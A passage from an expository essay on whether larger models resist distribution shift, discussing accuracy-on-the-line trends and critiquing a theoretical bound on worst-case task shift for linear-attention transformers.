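This argument does not involve the number of parameters. A larger classifier will stay near the line if it keeps the smaller one's correct answers and adds more in roughly the usual order of difficulty. It can leave the line by getting a different set of pictures right, as the pretrained networks in the study by Andreassen and colleagues did partway through fine-tuning.

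Mania and Sra suspect that CLIP is above the ImageNet-V2 trend for the same reason, but they didn't test CLIP's predictions. They also don't know why ordinary classifiers make such similar mistakes. If the reason is shared training data, a larger model trained on the same data should stay near the trend. If the reason is similar architectures, a very different network could depart from the trend without new data.

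### Worst-case changes of task

A recent result about language models makes a bolder claim for size. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, analyze a one-layer transformer with linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. The model sees N solved examples of a linear regression problem in its prompt and predicts the answer to a new one. Each task has its own weight vector, and the shift changes the distribution of these vectors by up to a distance ρ. Their bound is

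worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/h) + C₂ρ²/√N + terms of order 1/N,

where d is the number of inputs and h is the size of each attention head, the part of the model that computes attention. If the term with h dominates, quadrupling h doubles the shift that the model can tolerate for a given increase in error. The tolerated shift therefore grows with the square root of capacity. But the ρ² term doesn't shrink as h grows, so for a fixed number of examples the guaranteed range eventually stops expanding.

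The dependence on h also rests on an assumption by Zhang and colleagues that the model's sensitivity to a change of task is proportional to √(d/h), but the lemma they cite for this contains no h. They show in another lemma that the fully trained model performs ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The formula for that model's predictions contains no h either, so it is unclear why a larger head would make them more stable.

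They also tested 21 published language models with wrong labels on some of the examples in the prompt. Among Qwen2.5 models given eight examples on a safety-classification task, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy above 70% until 51% of the labels were wrong. The limit was 59% for the 3-billion-parameter model but only 47% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Wrong labels are deliberate interference, though, and don't correspond exactly to the shift in the theorem.

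The theorem concerns something different from most natural shifts. It keeps the inputs the same and changes the rule that connects them to the answers, the reverse of what Tripuraneni, Hao and their colleagues study. It also bounds the error on the worst change of task within a given distance, whereas a new hospital or a later year brings one particular change, which may be far from the worst. A larger model could therefore have a better worst-case guarantee and still do no better on the shift that occurs.
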